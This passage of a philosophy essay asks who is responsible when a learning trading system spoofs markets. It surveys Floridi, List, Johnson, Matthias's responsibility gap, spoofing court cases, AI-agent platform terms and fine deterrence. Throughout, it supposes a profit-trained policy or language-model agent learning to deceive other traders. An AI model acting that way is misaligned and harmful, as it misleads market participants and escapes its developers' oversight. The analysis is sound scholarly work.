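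He is right that we often assess conduct without blaming anyone, but his examples give weaker support to the claim that a machine can do wrong. Oedipus had a mind, and he blinded himself because he understood what he had done. Parents correct a toddler partly because the toddler will one day be responsible. The dog is the nearest parallel, but Véliz could agree that the rescue was good, and that the dog caused it, without calling the dog a moral agent. The spoofing system caused a $9 loss in the same sense. If "wrong" means only that a harmful pattern of orders broke a standard that people had good reason to set, the system did wrong. Anyone who thinks that wrongdoing implies some failure on the wrongdoer's part will find that definition too weak.

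Floridi also has a practical reason for naming the program as the source of what it does. Teams write software, managers make decisions that matter as much as the code, and many components come from elsewhere, so it can be impossible to find one person who is the source. Naming the program ends the search for that person, though Véliz would say the search ends too early.

### Is a storm evil too?

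If causing harm is enough to make something a wrongdoer, then a storm that destroys houses and a broken thermostat that freezes a patient both seem to be wrongdoers.

Floridi replies that neither an ordinary thermostat nor a storm meets the conditions for being an agent. The thermostat reacts to the temperature but does not change state by itself or learn. A storm does change by itself, but what happens to it does not alter the laws that govern it. He does accept as an agent an imaginary hospital thermostat that monitors patients' well-being and can revise its own criteria. It would be morally good if it kept the patients' well-being close enough to the level people wanted for them.

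The reply deals with storms, but the boundary still lets in some strange cases. Floridi counts a paint as an agent, at one level of abstraction, when its electrical properties change as the structure beneath it vibrates. A river may also qualify, because each flood reshapes its bed and so changes how it responds to the next flood. This would look like adaptation to an observer who can't see the bed. Floridi could say that this is a poor level at which to study rivers, but then the choice of level would determine what counts as an agent, which the three conditions were meant to do.

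Floridi also considers a company that sells a game with something like Menace as the opponent. He says the software behaves unethically if it still loses after a reasonable period of learning, because the game might then fail in the market. Most people would call that a defect. The same calculation applies to a disappointing game and a spoof, so whatever makes the spoof a moral matter must come from people's reasons for choosing the limit.

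### Companies have no feelings either

Another argument for the second view starts from companies. A company feels nothing, yet people say that it broke a promise or ought to have known better, and many of them mean this literally. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in a 2011 book that some organised groups are agents, distinct from their members, and that others can hold them responsible. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List extends the argument to AI, and his examples include financial trading systems.

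List says that an intentional agent represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on both representations. Economists explain firms' behaviour by assuming that firms have beliefs and goals. If we cannot explain something's behaviour without such an assumption, List argues, we have provisional grounds for thinking it true. He adds that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' picture of a rational agent better than any human being. A learned trading policy may fit it about as well, since the easiest way to predict its orders is often to work out what would make money. A system that follows a few fixed rules is easier to predict by reading the rules, and List allows that some weaker systems are better seen as advanced tools.

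Being an agent in this sense is not enough for responsibility. Animals are intentional agents too, and nobody should hold them responsible. List adapts three further conditions from his work with Pettit:

- Moral agency: the entity can judge its choices right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements.
- Knowledge: it has the information it needs to make such judgements, or reasonable access to it.
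- Control: it has the control required to choose between its options.

Feeling is not among these conditions, so people who reject Véliz's account can still hold this view. But it is much more demanding than Floridi's. A learned policy arguably has control, since it can bid, wait or cancel, and nothing outside forces it to spoof. It lacks the required knowledge, because its inputs don't show that anyone has been misled, and it cannot judge its choices right or wrong. A fixed-rule system also lacks this knowledge and judgement, and may not have options at all. On List's account, neither system is responsible for a spoof.

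A language-model agent comes closer to meeting these conditions. It can read the exchange's rulebook and work out who would lose from a spoof, so it probably meets the knowledge condition. The software around it usually leaves it some choice of orders. It can also state moral judgements, but it is uncertain whether its orders respond to them. Pettit calls an agent "conversable" if others can challenge its conduct with reasons and get reasons back. A compliance officer can tell a language-model agent that its bids are misleading people, and the agent may apologise and withdraw them. To be fully conversable, it would also have to tell good objections from bad ones, rather than do whatever the last message asked. List wrote before such agents were common, and did not claim that any truly conversable AI existed.

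List acknowledges a weakness in the comparison with companies. A company may be able to respond to moral reasons only because its members can. When an ethics committee cancels a deceptive product, people who understand deception make the decision, and a trading system has no such members. List replies that the whole system needs to respond to reasons, and that a machine could do this through a different mechanism. This is a fair reply about what is possible in principle, but the example of companies is not evidence that anything without people inside it has ever met the conditions. Hakli and Mäkelä, whom List cites, draw the opposite conclusion from the comparison and deny that either robots or groups are morally responsible.

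Many trading desks combine people and software. At the University of Oxford's workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), David Storrs-Fox discussed whether such a mixed group can be blameworthy.

List does not argue that machines must be responsible because nobody else is. By that reasoning, a hurricane would be responsible for the damage it causes. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system itself is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take on full responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality. A trading system that is itself fit to be held responsible is mostly theoretical at present, so nearly every system would need a representative.

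### What sanctions could mean

Floridi lists three sanctions for artificial agents that do wrong and matches each with a human one. Monitoring and modifying the system corresponds to mild social censure, moving it to a disconnected part of the network corresponds to isolation, and deleting it without a backup corresponds to execution. He notes that antivirus programs already offer a similar range of measures against infected files.

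In the spoofing case, correction could mean retraining the policy with a penalty for large gaps between displayed and real demand. Disconnection could mean that the exchange refuses the system's orders. Both would protect other traders, and neither depends on whether the system is a moral agent. Deletion may not stop the spoofing, because the firm may have copies, and a new policy trained on the same objective in a similar market may well learn to spoof too. If the agent is the policy together with its training, deleting the policy removes only part of the agent.

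A system can be fined only if there is money to take. List suggests that assets, financial guarantees or insurance could back an AI system, so that either the system or its legal representatives could pay compensation. He also quotes a 2017 European Parliament report that recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would have to make good any damage they caused. A trading system with its own account could repay the buyers their $9, but the money would still have come from its owner, or from profits the owner would otherwise have kept.

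Floridi does not regard any of his three measures as punishment. He compares re-engineering a harmful system to raising a river's banks to prevent a flood. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient about future military robots that would feel no pain, goes further. It describes a state called "machine guilt", in which a robot represents that it has done something wrong and how serious the wrong was, and then revises how it evaluates similar actions. Criticism from people would trigger this state. The essay treats human guilt as partly a mechanism for correcting errors, and holds that a machine could have this mechanism without the unpleasant feeling.

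People might accept the idea more readily than philosophers do. The essay reports an experiment in which a robot called Robovie wrongly told people they had lost a game. Afterwards, 65 per cent of them thought Robovie was at least somewhat accountable, whereas nobody said this of a vending machine. But the experimenters were secretly controlling the robot, so the result shows how readily people blame a machine that only seems to act on its own.

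An ordinary learned policy has nothing like machine guilt. A fine included in its training changes which orders it sends in the same way a change in trading costs would, and nothing in the policy marks the fine as a response to wrongdoing rather than an expense. A language-model agent with a lasting memory could come closer. It could record a compliance officer's criticism, note why the bids were misleading, and consult the note before placing similar orders. That would be useful correction, and the agent would be responding to a moral reason, at least in form. But it would hardly be punishment if Véliz is right that an algorithm has no freedom or comfort that it values.

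## The view that the wrong belongs to people and firms

People who hold the third view would say that punishing a trading system misses the real wrongdoers. Someone at the firm chose profit as the objective, someone built a simulator in which spoofing was profitable, and someone connected the resulting system to a live market. On this view, these people are responsible for any wrong, and they used the program to commit it.

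### Johnson's landmine

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, gives a well-known defence of this view. She begins with a standard account of action, on which behaviour is open to moral judgement if it meets five conditions:

1. The agent has mental states, including beliefs, desires and an intention to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly.
3. The mental states cause the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect in the world.
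5. The effect falls on someone who can be helped or harmed.

A spoofing system meets the last four conditions if we count its internal calculations as mental states. The calculations cause its orders, the orders move the price, and the buyers lose $9. But Johnson thinks it fails the first condition because, even if we called its internal states mental, it would lack an intention to act that comes from freedom. Two people can have the same beliefs and desires about a victim, and only one picks up the gun. Johnson attributes the difference to their freedom, which she admits is mysterious. She also grants that some programs are not deterministic, and says we cannot know whether this resembles human freedom. That is a weak basis for her conclusion that computers can never be moral agents, but the rest of her argument does not need it.

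Johnson distinguishes artefacts from natural objects. A landmine explodes as automatically as a rock falls, but a designer made it to explode under pressure and soldiers chose where to put it. If it kills a child years after the war, neither the designer nor the soldiers intended that death, yet their purposes explain why the mine was there and why it went off. Johnson says the designer, artefact and user acted together. The mine is not a moral agent, but it is not morally neutral either, and we can criticise its design as well as the people who laid it.

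Johnson disagrees with Floridi, who judged a hospital carer from security footage alone. She thinks that any description that separates a machine's behaviour from the people who made and use it is the wrong basis for deciding whether the machine is a moral agent.

Johnson also considers machines that learn. Her example is a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in each, and learns the most efficient way into each kind of machine. After a while neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it does this. Johnson thinks this changes nothing, because the program learns as its designer programmed it to learn. She says people who release something whose effects they cannot foresee are engaging in "risky behavior" and should be careful.

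The people behind the worm wanted it to break into computers, and the program learned only how to do so. But the developers of a trading policy may have wanted only profit, and the policy learned to deceive without their intending it. Their purposes explain why the system was in the market seeking gains, but did not include deceiving anyone. Johnson's argument therefore supports a charge of carelessness against these developers. It supports a charge of deception only against someone who wrote the spoof into the rules, or who saw what the policy was doing and let it continue.

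In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) similarly argues that machines are not morally responsible because, even if they choose their actions, their designers determined in advance the beliefs and desires on which they choose. This is true of a trading policy's objective, but less true of what the policy has learned from the market about how other traders react to large bids.

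### Traders, analysts and engineers

Johnson's "designer" and "user" are usually whole teams. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the "problem of many hands" with Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and a poor response to accident reports all contributed, and the two researchers who analysed the accidents found it hard to blame any one person.

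The people in a trading firm also belong to different professions. *Ethics Of High Frequency Trading* recounts a 2013 argument by Michael Davis, Andrew Kumiega and Ben Van Vliet that this mixture of traders, quantitative analysts and programmers can itself produce ethical conflicts. A trader who is a chartered financial analyst must put clients' interests before her own and must not distort prices to mislead others. Under the 1999 code of two computing societies, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, software engineers must act consistently with the public interest and should approve software only if they have good grounds for believing it is safe and properly tested. Analysts trained in statistics have guidelines on sound methods and honest reporting. Other analysts call themselves financial engineers, and when Davis and his colleagues wrote, the codes of three associations in that field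 did not discuss the ethics of automation.

All three people can miss a spoof that the policy has learned. The analyst checks that the policy's profits in the simulator are statistically sound. The engineer checks that the software runs the policy correctly and respects its position limits. The trader checks that it makes money for the client. Only the trader's code of conduct mentions manipulation, and she cannot read the policy. The engineer could inspect the orders it sends, but he may never have learned what a spoof looks like. Culley's thesis on automated trading cites the observation that coders are generally not well versed in legal concepts.

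Even someone who sees the problem may be pressured to judge it as a member of another profession would. In 1986 Robert Lund, vice-president of engineering at the company that made the space shuttle's boosters, opposed launching Challenger in the cold. A senior colleague told him to think like a manager. Lund then approved the launch, and the shuttle broke up shortly after take-off.

The division of labour may matter less than this suggests. Culley reviews research by Borch and Lange, which found that algorithms blur the traditional boundaries between trading, risk control and support staff. The hydrologist who built a trading platform in six days did all three jobs alone, and people who work that way cannot say that checking for manipulation was somebody else's job.

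Some of the academics who described the conflict also worked on a remedy. In *The Rationale for AT 9000*, Van Vliet, Cooper and colleagues (2013) argued that the industry should regulate its own safety through a quality-management standard for automated trading, modelled on the ISO 9000 standards that manufacturers use. One standard for the whole firm would at least give the three professions a shared procedure. However, quality management mostly ensures that a system meets its specification. If the specification is to maximise profit within a position limit, a policy that spoofs reliably could pass. The standard would have to list deception as a defect, and someone would have to know how to test for it.

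Cooper, Davis, Kumiega and colleagues (2020) are more optimistic in *Ethics for Automated Financial Markets*. They think prudent and ethical trading systems will make markets more effective if regulators do not restrict them excessively, and that this is largely happening already. Even if they are right about markets in general, the buyers in a particular spoof could still have a complaint against someone.

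### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that sometimes no one is responsible for a harm. He ties responsibility to control. Someone who lights a candle in the usual way and burns the house down is responsible, because everyone knows candles can start fires. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the buyer had no reason to expect it.

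Learning machines fit neither case. Matthias imagines a lift system in an office tower that uses reinforcement learning to reduce waiting times. One day it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer implemented the learning correctly, but the system has since adjusted itself to the tower's traffic. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this delay.

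Here is the argument for a trading policy that continues to learn in the live market and has learned to spoof:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. The policy's behaviour depends on what it has met in the market as well as on its original program, and nobody can read its future orders from the numbers that make it up.
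3. The policy learns by trial and error, so it will make some errors even if its developers make none.
4. Nobody can supervise it order by order, because it trades too fast.
5. Therefore nobody had enough control over the spoofing to be responsible for it.
6. The policy is not responsible either.
7. Therefore nobody is responsible for the spoofing.

Matthias focused on the human side and does not argue for the sixth step, though Véliz and Floridi would both grant it. Matthias adds that society cannot solve the problem by giving up such machines, because tasks like planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complex for fixed programs. This is much less convincing for trading. A firm can use fixed rules, or freeze a policy after training and test the frozen version before it sends any orders. The firm would lose some profit, but the rest of society would hardly be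 affected.

The inference to the fifth step is the weakest part of the argument. Matthias considers the reply that developers can predict a learning machine statistically, and rejects it because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. But we often blame people for taking risks whose exact outcome they could not predict, such as driving through a town at twice the speed limit. Similarly, we can blame the developers even if they did not foresee the bids for 5,000 shares, as long as they knew that a policy trained on profit might find ways to mislead traders who read the order book.

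Firms can now know that a trading system might learn market abuse on its own. Azzutti and Stiehl's *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* describes trading agents that could discover both old and new forms of abuse without being instructed to. It also warns that rules based on intent and causation may then stop working, which is a legal version of the responsibility gap. This warning makes it harder to argue that there is a moral gap too, since a firm that has read it can't claim to be surprised when its system starts spoofing. The Stanford encyclopedia gives a parallel from the early internet, when a programmer released an experimental worm that copied itself much faster than he expected. It was debatable whether he had been negligent, because so few people had experience of worms, but nobody would accept that excuse today.

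### Replies to the gap

In a footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he calls this "a different point", while many of his critics consider it the main one. We blame a drunk driver for a crash even though he could not control the car at the time, because he could control how much he drank. Similarly, we can trace blame for a spoof back to the decision to let an untested policy trade. Testing need not be expensive, since a firm that trained its policy in a simulator can replay the policy's orders there with an imaginary seller.

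This reply does not cover a firm that tested its policy thoroughly, watched it every day, and switched it off at the first suspicious pattern, but only after the buyers had lost $9. Nobody at the firm was careless, so if there is a responsibility gap, it is here. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide Matthias's problem into four gaps, which helps to show how large this one is. There is a gap in culpability when nobody deserves blame. There is a gap in moral accountability when the people involved cannot explain to others what the system did and why they relied on it, and a gap in public accountability when citizens cannot get such an explanation from public bodies. There is a gap in active responsibility when the people who build and use systems don't recognise their duty to prevent harm. The careful firm leaves only a gap in culpability, because it took its duty seriously and can tell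 the buyers what happened and return their money.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that a gap is not necessarily a problem. On that view, what remains is probably not troubling. Matthias's own first example supports this. When a technician loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost. Harms that are nobody's fault are often just accidents, but it would be troubling if a firm kept profiting from a series of them.

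In 2015, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested that a person of high enough standing could volunteer to accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even if nothing else connects that person to the outcome. A head of trading could make the same promise about a policy, and some regulators already require firms to name a manager who answers for such systems. But a promise can't make someone blameworthy for an act that was not their fault, just as a mother who pays her son's speeding fine doesn't become guilty of speeding. Maximilian Kiener's 2022 version avoids this difficulty. He thinks people can take on answerability, the duty to explain themselves to those who were harmed, just by saying that they do. This would be of some use to the buyers if the volunteer had enough authority to find out what happened, but of very little use if the firm put forward the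 junior employee who switches the system on.

Daniel Tigard rejects the problem altogether in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. He argues that responsibility is a flexible process in which we ask what an act shows about the person who did it, demand reasons, and impose sanctions. We can do some of these without the others and still leave no gap. When a new technology causes harm, people adapt these practices. They question the developers, change the system and revise their expectations of everyone involved. Tigard is right that we can still do much of what we want after a spoof. But Matthias could reply that he was asking only whether anyone deserves blame, and that adapting our practices does not answer that question. They disagree partly about how much the word "responsibility" should cover.

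The lawyer Mihailis Diamantis attributes the wrong to the company rather than to the individuals in it. Under US federal law, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If software replaces the employee and does the same thing, there may be no guilty employee and so no guilty company, which gives firms a perverse reason to automate. *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) proposes that the law should treat a company's algorithms as part of the company's mind. Diamantis adapts this idea from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued that a notebook can be part of a forgetful man's memory if he relies on it as other people rely on their own memories. Under the test in *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), an algorithm's conduct is the company's own if the company controls the algorithm and benefits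 from it.

A trading firm that runs its own policy easily passes this test, since it can retrain the policy or switch it off, and it keeps the $8. The proposal also avoids the problem of many hands, because nobody has to work out which analyst or engineer was at fault before holding the firm to account. It is less clear who is responsible when a vendor trains the policy, a broker hosts it and a client takes the profit, because control and benefit then belong to different parties. The proposal is also easier to accept as a rule about liability than as a theory of blame, since the shareholders who pay the fine may have known as little about the spoof as the buyers did.

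The Irish Times (2023) reports that Matthias now thinks closing the gap means tackling large technology companies and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. This view is closer to Johnson's and Diamantis's than to that of his original paper, which treated the gap as a consequence of how learning machines work.

None of these replies fits well when several carefully tested systems react to one another and produce a crash that no single firm caused. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* criticises regulators for placing legal responsibility on those who design and apply algorithms, as if each disturbance in the market could be traced to one faulty component. Anyone who holds that the wrong belongs to people and firms must conclude either that nobody did wrong in such a crash, or that the wrong lay in running the systems together, which no single firm decided to do.

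### Whose mind the courts examined

Four court cases show how judges apply this view. All involved programs that followed fixed rules, so someone had decided in advance what each program would do.

Michael Coscia, who owned a small firm, Panther Energy Trading, hired a programmer in 2011 to write two programs for trading futures. Each program placed a small order on one side of the market and large orders on the other. It cancelled the large orders when the small one had traded, when a large one began to trade, or after a fraction of a second. The programmer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act as decoys. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36 per cent of Coscia's small orders traded, but only 0.08 per cent of his large ones did. A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud in 2015, and a federal appeals court upheld the convictions in *United States v. Coscia*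 (2017).

The US offence of spoofing requires intent to cancel, and the judges looked for that intent in Coscia's mind. They treated the design of the programs as evidence of what he wanted. If he had asked only for profit and a learning system had found the same sequence, the programmer would have had no conversation about decoys to recount. The fill rates would have been just as lopsided, but on their own they would have been evidence only of what the system did, not of what Coscia intended. He might well have gone free, unless prosecutors could show that he had noticed the pattern and left the system running.

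The defendant in *United States v. Thakkar* was Jitesh Thakkar, a programmer whose company wrote software for the British trader Navinder Sarao. Lange's *Cultures of high frequency trading* describes the accusation that Sarao used automated programs to issue fake orders and move the market in his favour. Sarao later pleaded guilty. One function in Thakkar's software kept an order at the back of the queue by changing its size slightly whenever other orders arrived behind it. Prosecutors charged Thakkar with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting spoofing. At the trial in Chicago in 2019, the judge acquitted him of conspiracy because there was too little evidence of an agreement between the two men. The jury could not agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped them.

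Here the court examined what the toolmaker knew about his customer's plans. The function might have made him suspicious, because most people who want to trade would rather be at the front of the queue, but that would not mean he knew what the customer planned. A learning system would have made the prosecution harder still. A vendor who supplies a general-purpose learner has no suspicious function to explain, and the customer may have no plan for him to know about. Johnson would still count such a vendor among those who acted and would ask whether he had been careful, which was not at issue in the criminal charges.

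*Quoine v B2C2* was a civil case about a broken contract. In April 2017 an oversight left Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore without most of its usual quotes. Its software wrongly classed some customers' loans as no longer covered, and bought ether for those customers at whatever price was available. The remaining offers came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program had a fallback price of about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that a contract should not stand if one side knew that the other was making a fundamental mistake. But nobody on either side knew about the trades when they happened.

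In 2020 the majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal asked whether B2C2's programmer, at any point from writing the program to the trades, knew that only a mistaken party would ever accept such a price and meant to take advantage of the mistake. They found that he did not, and B2C2 won its contract claim. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the mistake obvious.

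The trial judge stressed that these programs did only what they were programmed to do, and left open how the law should treat a system that could be said to have a mind of its own. If a learned policy had set B2C2's price, its developer might not have known that the policy would ever quote 10 bitcoin. On the majority's approach, he would have had no guilty knowledge, so B2C2 would have won even more easily. Mance's approach would give the same answer whether a person or a training process had set the price.

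In the Norwegian case, a program belonging to Timber Hill, part of a large US brokerage group, lost money to two day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby. They noticed that the program changed its quotes by a fixed step after each trade, however small. They bought a little at a time until the price had risen, then sold a larger holding back to the program at the higher price. A lower court convicted them of market manipulation in 2010, but Norway's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2012.

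The two men understood the program and meant to profit from it, so their state of mind was fairly clear. The case depended on whether their trades had given the market misleading signals or produced an artificial price. The trades were real, and Timber Hill had chosen how its program would respond to them. Culley mentions a paper in which Arnoldi asks whether deceiving an algorithm is market abuse if a human trader would not have been fooled. Replacing the two men with a learning system would probably not have changed the result, because the test concerned the trades and their effect. If Timber Hill had used a learning system, the case might never have arisen, because after enough losses the system would have stopped raising its price for tiny purchases.

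Whether a trading system learns its policy matters most where guilt depends on what someone intended or knew when they designed the program. These cases also fit the third view best, because the wrong lies in a particular person's state of mind. To keep that person answerable for a learned policy, the law would also have to cover carelessness, or what the firm knew once the policy was trading.

### Can a contract move the responsibility?

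Firms use their terms to settle who is responsible for a system. Finder reviewed the public disclosures of five US platforms that began offering AI trading agents to retail customers in 2026 and found that all five place the risk of investment decisions on the customer.

| Platform | Who bears the risk | Some of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | The customer assumes all risk for the agent's trades; Robinhood does not control, supervise or audit connected agents | Separately funded account; a notification for each trade |
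| Public | The customer alone judges whether a strategy is suitable and checks the instructions | The customer approves each agent before it starts |
| SoFi (Composer) | The customer makes the ultimate decision on every trade | The customer sets the rules and can test them on past data |
| Coinbase | The customer takes full responsibility for trading activity | Isolated sub-account; limits on capital, assets and trade size |
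| Webull | The customer checks orders and monitors positions; Webull accepts no liability for losses from AI-directed decisions | No separate sub-account described |

The industry's compensation scheme does not cover an agent's bad purchase either. It replaces assets that go missing when a brokerage fails. According to Finder, a committee of the House of Representatives asked the US securities regulator in June who is accountable when the agent makes the decision, and the regulator had not publicly replied.

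A contract can move some responsibilities. A babysitter who agrees to watch a child takes on new duties, and she is to blame if she ignores them. A customer who understands that an agent may lose money, and accepts that risk for a chance of profit, has little to complain about when it buys a share that falls. But she may have accepted more than she could manage. Finder describes a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde, whose builder gave it $50,000 and the instruction to "make no mistakes". Within three days, it sent a stranger its entire holdings instead of the intended small tip. By its own account, the holdings were worth about a quarter of a million dollars.

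Blame for one's own conduct does not transfer in this way. In *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, Deborah Johnson and Thomas Powers ask whether acting on a client's behalf absolves someone of moral responsibility. For human agents, it usually does not. A broker who spoofs for a client has still deceived people, even if the client signed a form accepting all the consequences. Likewise, a platform that builds an agent carelessly, or connects one it has reason to distrust, has still been careless even if the customer signed. Culley cites a similar warning from Bryson, Diamantis and Grant that the law should never let artificial agents become "liability shields" for people who behave badly.

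The terms also bind only the people who agreed to them. Suppose a customer tells an agent to grow her savings, and the agent works out the spoof from the example at the start. The buyers who lose $9 have not agreed to give up their complaint against her or the platform.

She is also not well placed to stop it. If her app notifies her of each trade, she will learn that the agent bought 100 shares and sold them for $8 more, but not that it bid for 5,000 shares, because those bids never traded. The platform passed on the bids and their cancellations, and could have checked them. If responsibility depends on control, as Matthias thought, the contract assigns responsibility to the party with less control.

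## The view that law, not morality, is the right test

A firm building a trading system may never ask who would be to blame for a spoof, but it will want to know how much one could cost. People who hold the fourth view think outsiders should ask about the cost too, because firms will change their systems when the law makes manipulation unprofitable, and probably not before. Casey (2017) makes this argument in *Amoral Machines* about robots, mostly self-driving cars. It applies at least as well to trading systems, since their objective is usually profit.

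### Holmes's bad man

In an 1897 essay, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes sought to separate law from morality by advising readers to look at the law as a bad man would. The bad man cares nothing for his neighbours' ethical rules but wants to avoid paying damages and going to prison. Casey applies this idea to engineering and predicts that firms that maximise profit will build machines that minimise liability. Such firms have an incentive to reduce only the harm that a court would make them pay for.

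Casey imagines five teenagers who chase a ball into the path of a self-driving car. The car can hit them, or it can swerve and overturn, injuring its one passenger. If the firm must pay for every injury regardless of fault, one payout is cheaper than five, so the car should swerve. But if the teenagers' own carelessness bars them from compensation, hitting them costs the firm nothing, so the car should drive straight on. The liability rule changes which choice is more profitable, even though the two cases are morally identical.

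He also compares the firm's reasoning with the judge Learned Hand's test for negligence. Under this test, someone is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. Suppose a check on a trading system's orders costs $1 for every spoof it prevents. Each spoof costs the buyers $9, so skipping the check is careless. But Hand counted everyone's losses, while the firm counts only what it expects to pay. If it has to repay one loss in twenty, the check saves it 45 cents per spoof but costs it $1 plus the $8 profit.

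Casey says citizens will be "the true engineers of machine morality" and concludes that people who dislike what such machines do should change the law rather than lecture engineers.

An advantage of this view is that nobody has to decide what a machine understands. Courts already hold companies liable, and Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) remark that this precedent makes it hardly worth asking whether non-human agents can be legally responsible. The view also avoids moral disagreement, which can be wide even among experts. In a survey Casey cites, only 68 per cent of professional philosophers said they would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five.

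However, Casey's argument is mainly a prediction about firms. If firms ignore ethics, it doesn't follow that ethics is the wrong standard for judging them. That conclusion would follow more easily if firms were incapable of moral concern.

### Can an organisation have a conscience?

The philosopher John Ladd argued in *Morality and the Ideal of Rationality in Formal Organizations* (1970) that formal organisations, such as companies and government departments, cannot act for moral reasons. Their officials are supposed to choose whatever best serves the organisation's goals. They can consider a moral objection only if it affects those goals, for example because customers are angry, or if someone outside has imposed it as a limit. On this view, deceiving people is rational for the organisation when it works. Ladd therefore thought that it was a mistake to expect honesty or sympathy from organisations,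 and that society has to control them from outside. He did not welcome this, and considered the conflict with ordinary morality a source of alienation in industrial society.

Kenneth Goodpaster and John Matthews replied in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1982. A College of Charleston outline of their article, *Kenneth Goodpaster and John Matthews*, begins with their example of a steel executive who worked for desegregation as a private citizen but refused to use his company's economic power for the same cause. They thought this double standard was a mistake. Markets and governments both control companies from outside, and Goodpaster and Matthews wanted managers to exercise moral judgement as well. They pointed out that a company can earn less than the maximum profit without going out of business, and that companies already balance profit against other goals, such as stability.

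Goodpaster, in *The Concept of Corporate Responsibility* (1983), adds that courts, legislatures and regulators are organisations too. If they can give companies moral guidance, organisations can't be amoral by nature. This is a good reply to Ladd, whose argument covers government departments as much as companies. It is less effective against Casey, who needs only the weaker claim that profit usually wins.

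Goodpaster also says that a responsible organisation gathers information about its effects on other people, reasons morally about that information, reconciles the result with its other aims, and makes sure that its staff carry out the decision. Many trading firms could fail at the first step, by recording every cent of profit but not who lost money because of bids the firm cancelled.

*Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* opposes Goodpaster's analogy between companies and people, and recommends replacing business ethics with "business politics", which is close to Casey's remedy. But even if Goodpaster is right about firms, Ladd's description fits most trading systems well. Other people's losses affect the orders a profit-maximising policy places only through its objective or through limits set by someone else. A firm with a conscience would still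 have to control such a policy from outside, much as the law tries to control the firm.

### How large does a fine have to be?

Suppose manipulation earns a firm $1 million and regulators catch it 5 per cent of the time. A fine of $10 million sounds severe, but its expected cost is only $500,000, so the firm still comes out ahead on average. In general, manipulation is unprofitable only if

chance of being caught × total payment > gain

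With these numbers, the total payment has to exceed $20 million. If the firm must also hand back the $1 million, a fine of more than $19 million is enough. For the $8 spoof, the total payment would have to exceed $160.

The largest spoofing penalty so far is the $920 million that the bank JPMorgan agreed to pay in 2020 in a settlement with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. Over at least eight years, the bank's traders had placed hundreds of thousands of orders in precious-metals and Treasury futures that they intended to cancel. The total consisted of a $436 million fine, $312 million in compensation and $172 million in surrendered gains. The table compares this settlement with two other CFTC settlements, one with the trading firm Tower Research and one with Michael Coscia two years before his criminal trial. The comparison assumes that the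 surrendered sum was the whole gain in each case.

| CFTC settlement | Gain | Total payment | Chance of being caught at which spoofing breaks even | Total payment needed if the chance is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coscia and his firm, 2013 | $1.4m | $2.8m | 50% | $28m |
| Tower Research, 2019 | $10.5m | $67.5m | 16% | $210m |
| JPMorgan, 2020 | $172m | $920m | 19% | $3,440m |

If the chance of being caught was 5 per cent, even the record settlement was less than a third of what deterrence required. But the 5 per cent is only an illustration. Nobody knows the true figure, because nobody can count the spoofs that regulators miss. The table also leaves out legal fees, lost clients and prison. Coscia received a three-year sentence in 2016, and in 2023 a judge sent two former JPMorgan traders to prison, one for two years and the other for a year and a day.

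More recent penalties have been much smaller. In 2023 FINRA, which oversees US brokers, fined BofA Securities $24 million for 717 instances of spoofing in Treasury markets and for poor supervision. That is about $33,000 per instance. If the chance of being caught were 5 per cent, a fine of that size would deter only spoofs that earned less than about $1,700. In 2024 the US securities arm of the Canadian bank TD agreed to pay more than $20 million over a trader's spoofing. Those cases may have involved less money, so the smaller fines don't prove that deterrence has weakened.

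The law can also set penalties absurdly low. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three girls died in a Pinto. The company faced at most $30,000 in fines, according to a newspaper report that Goodpaster reproduces, and the jury acquitted it.

Casey's supporters can say that this is a case for larger fines or better surveillance. If regulators caught half of all manipulation, a $2 million fine would be enough to deter the $1 million scheme. This is a realistic hope in markets, because exchanges record every order and cancellation, whereas most kinds of fraud leave a much poorer record.

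Larger fines have a limit, though, because nobody can pay more than they have. A hobbyist with $50,000 and a 5 per cent chance of being caught faces an expected fine of at most $2,500, however large the legal penalty. The chance of being caught also depends on the method of manipulation. If a learning system found a method that earned $900,000 and was caught only 1 per cent of the time, the fine needed to deter it would rise from $20 million to $90 million. Regulators would have to keep adjusting their fines to methods they had not yet noticed.

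### A prohibition is not a price

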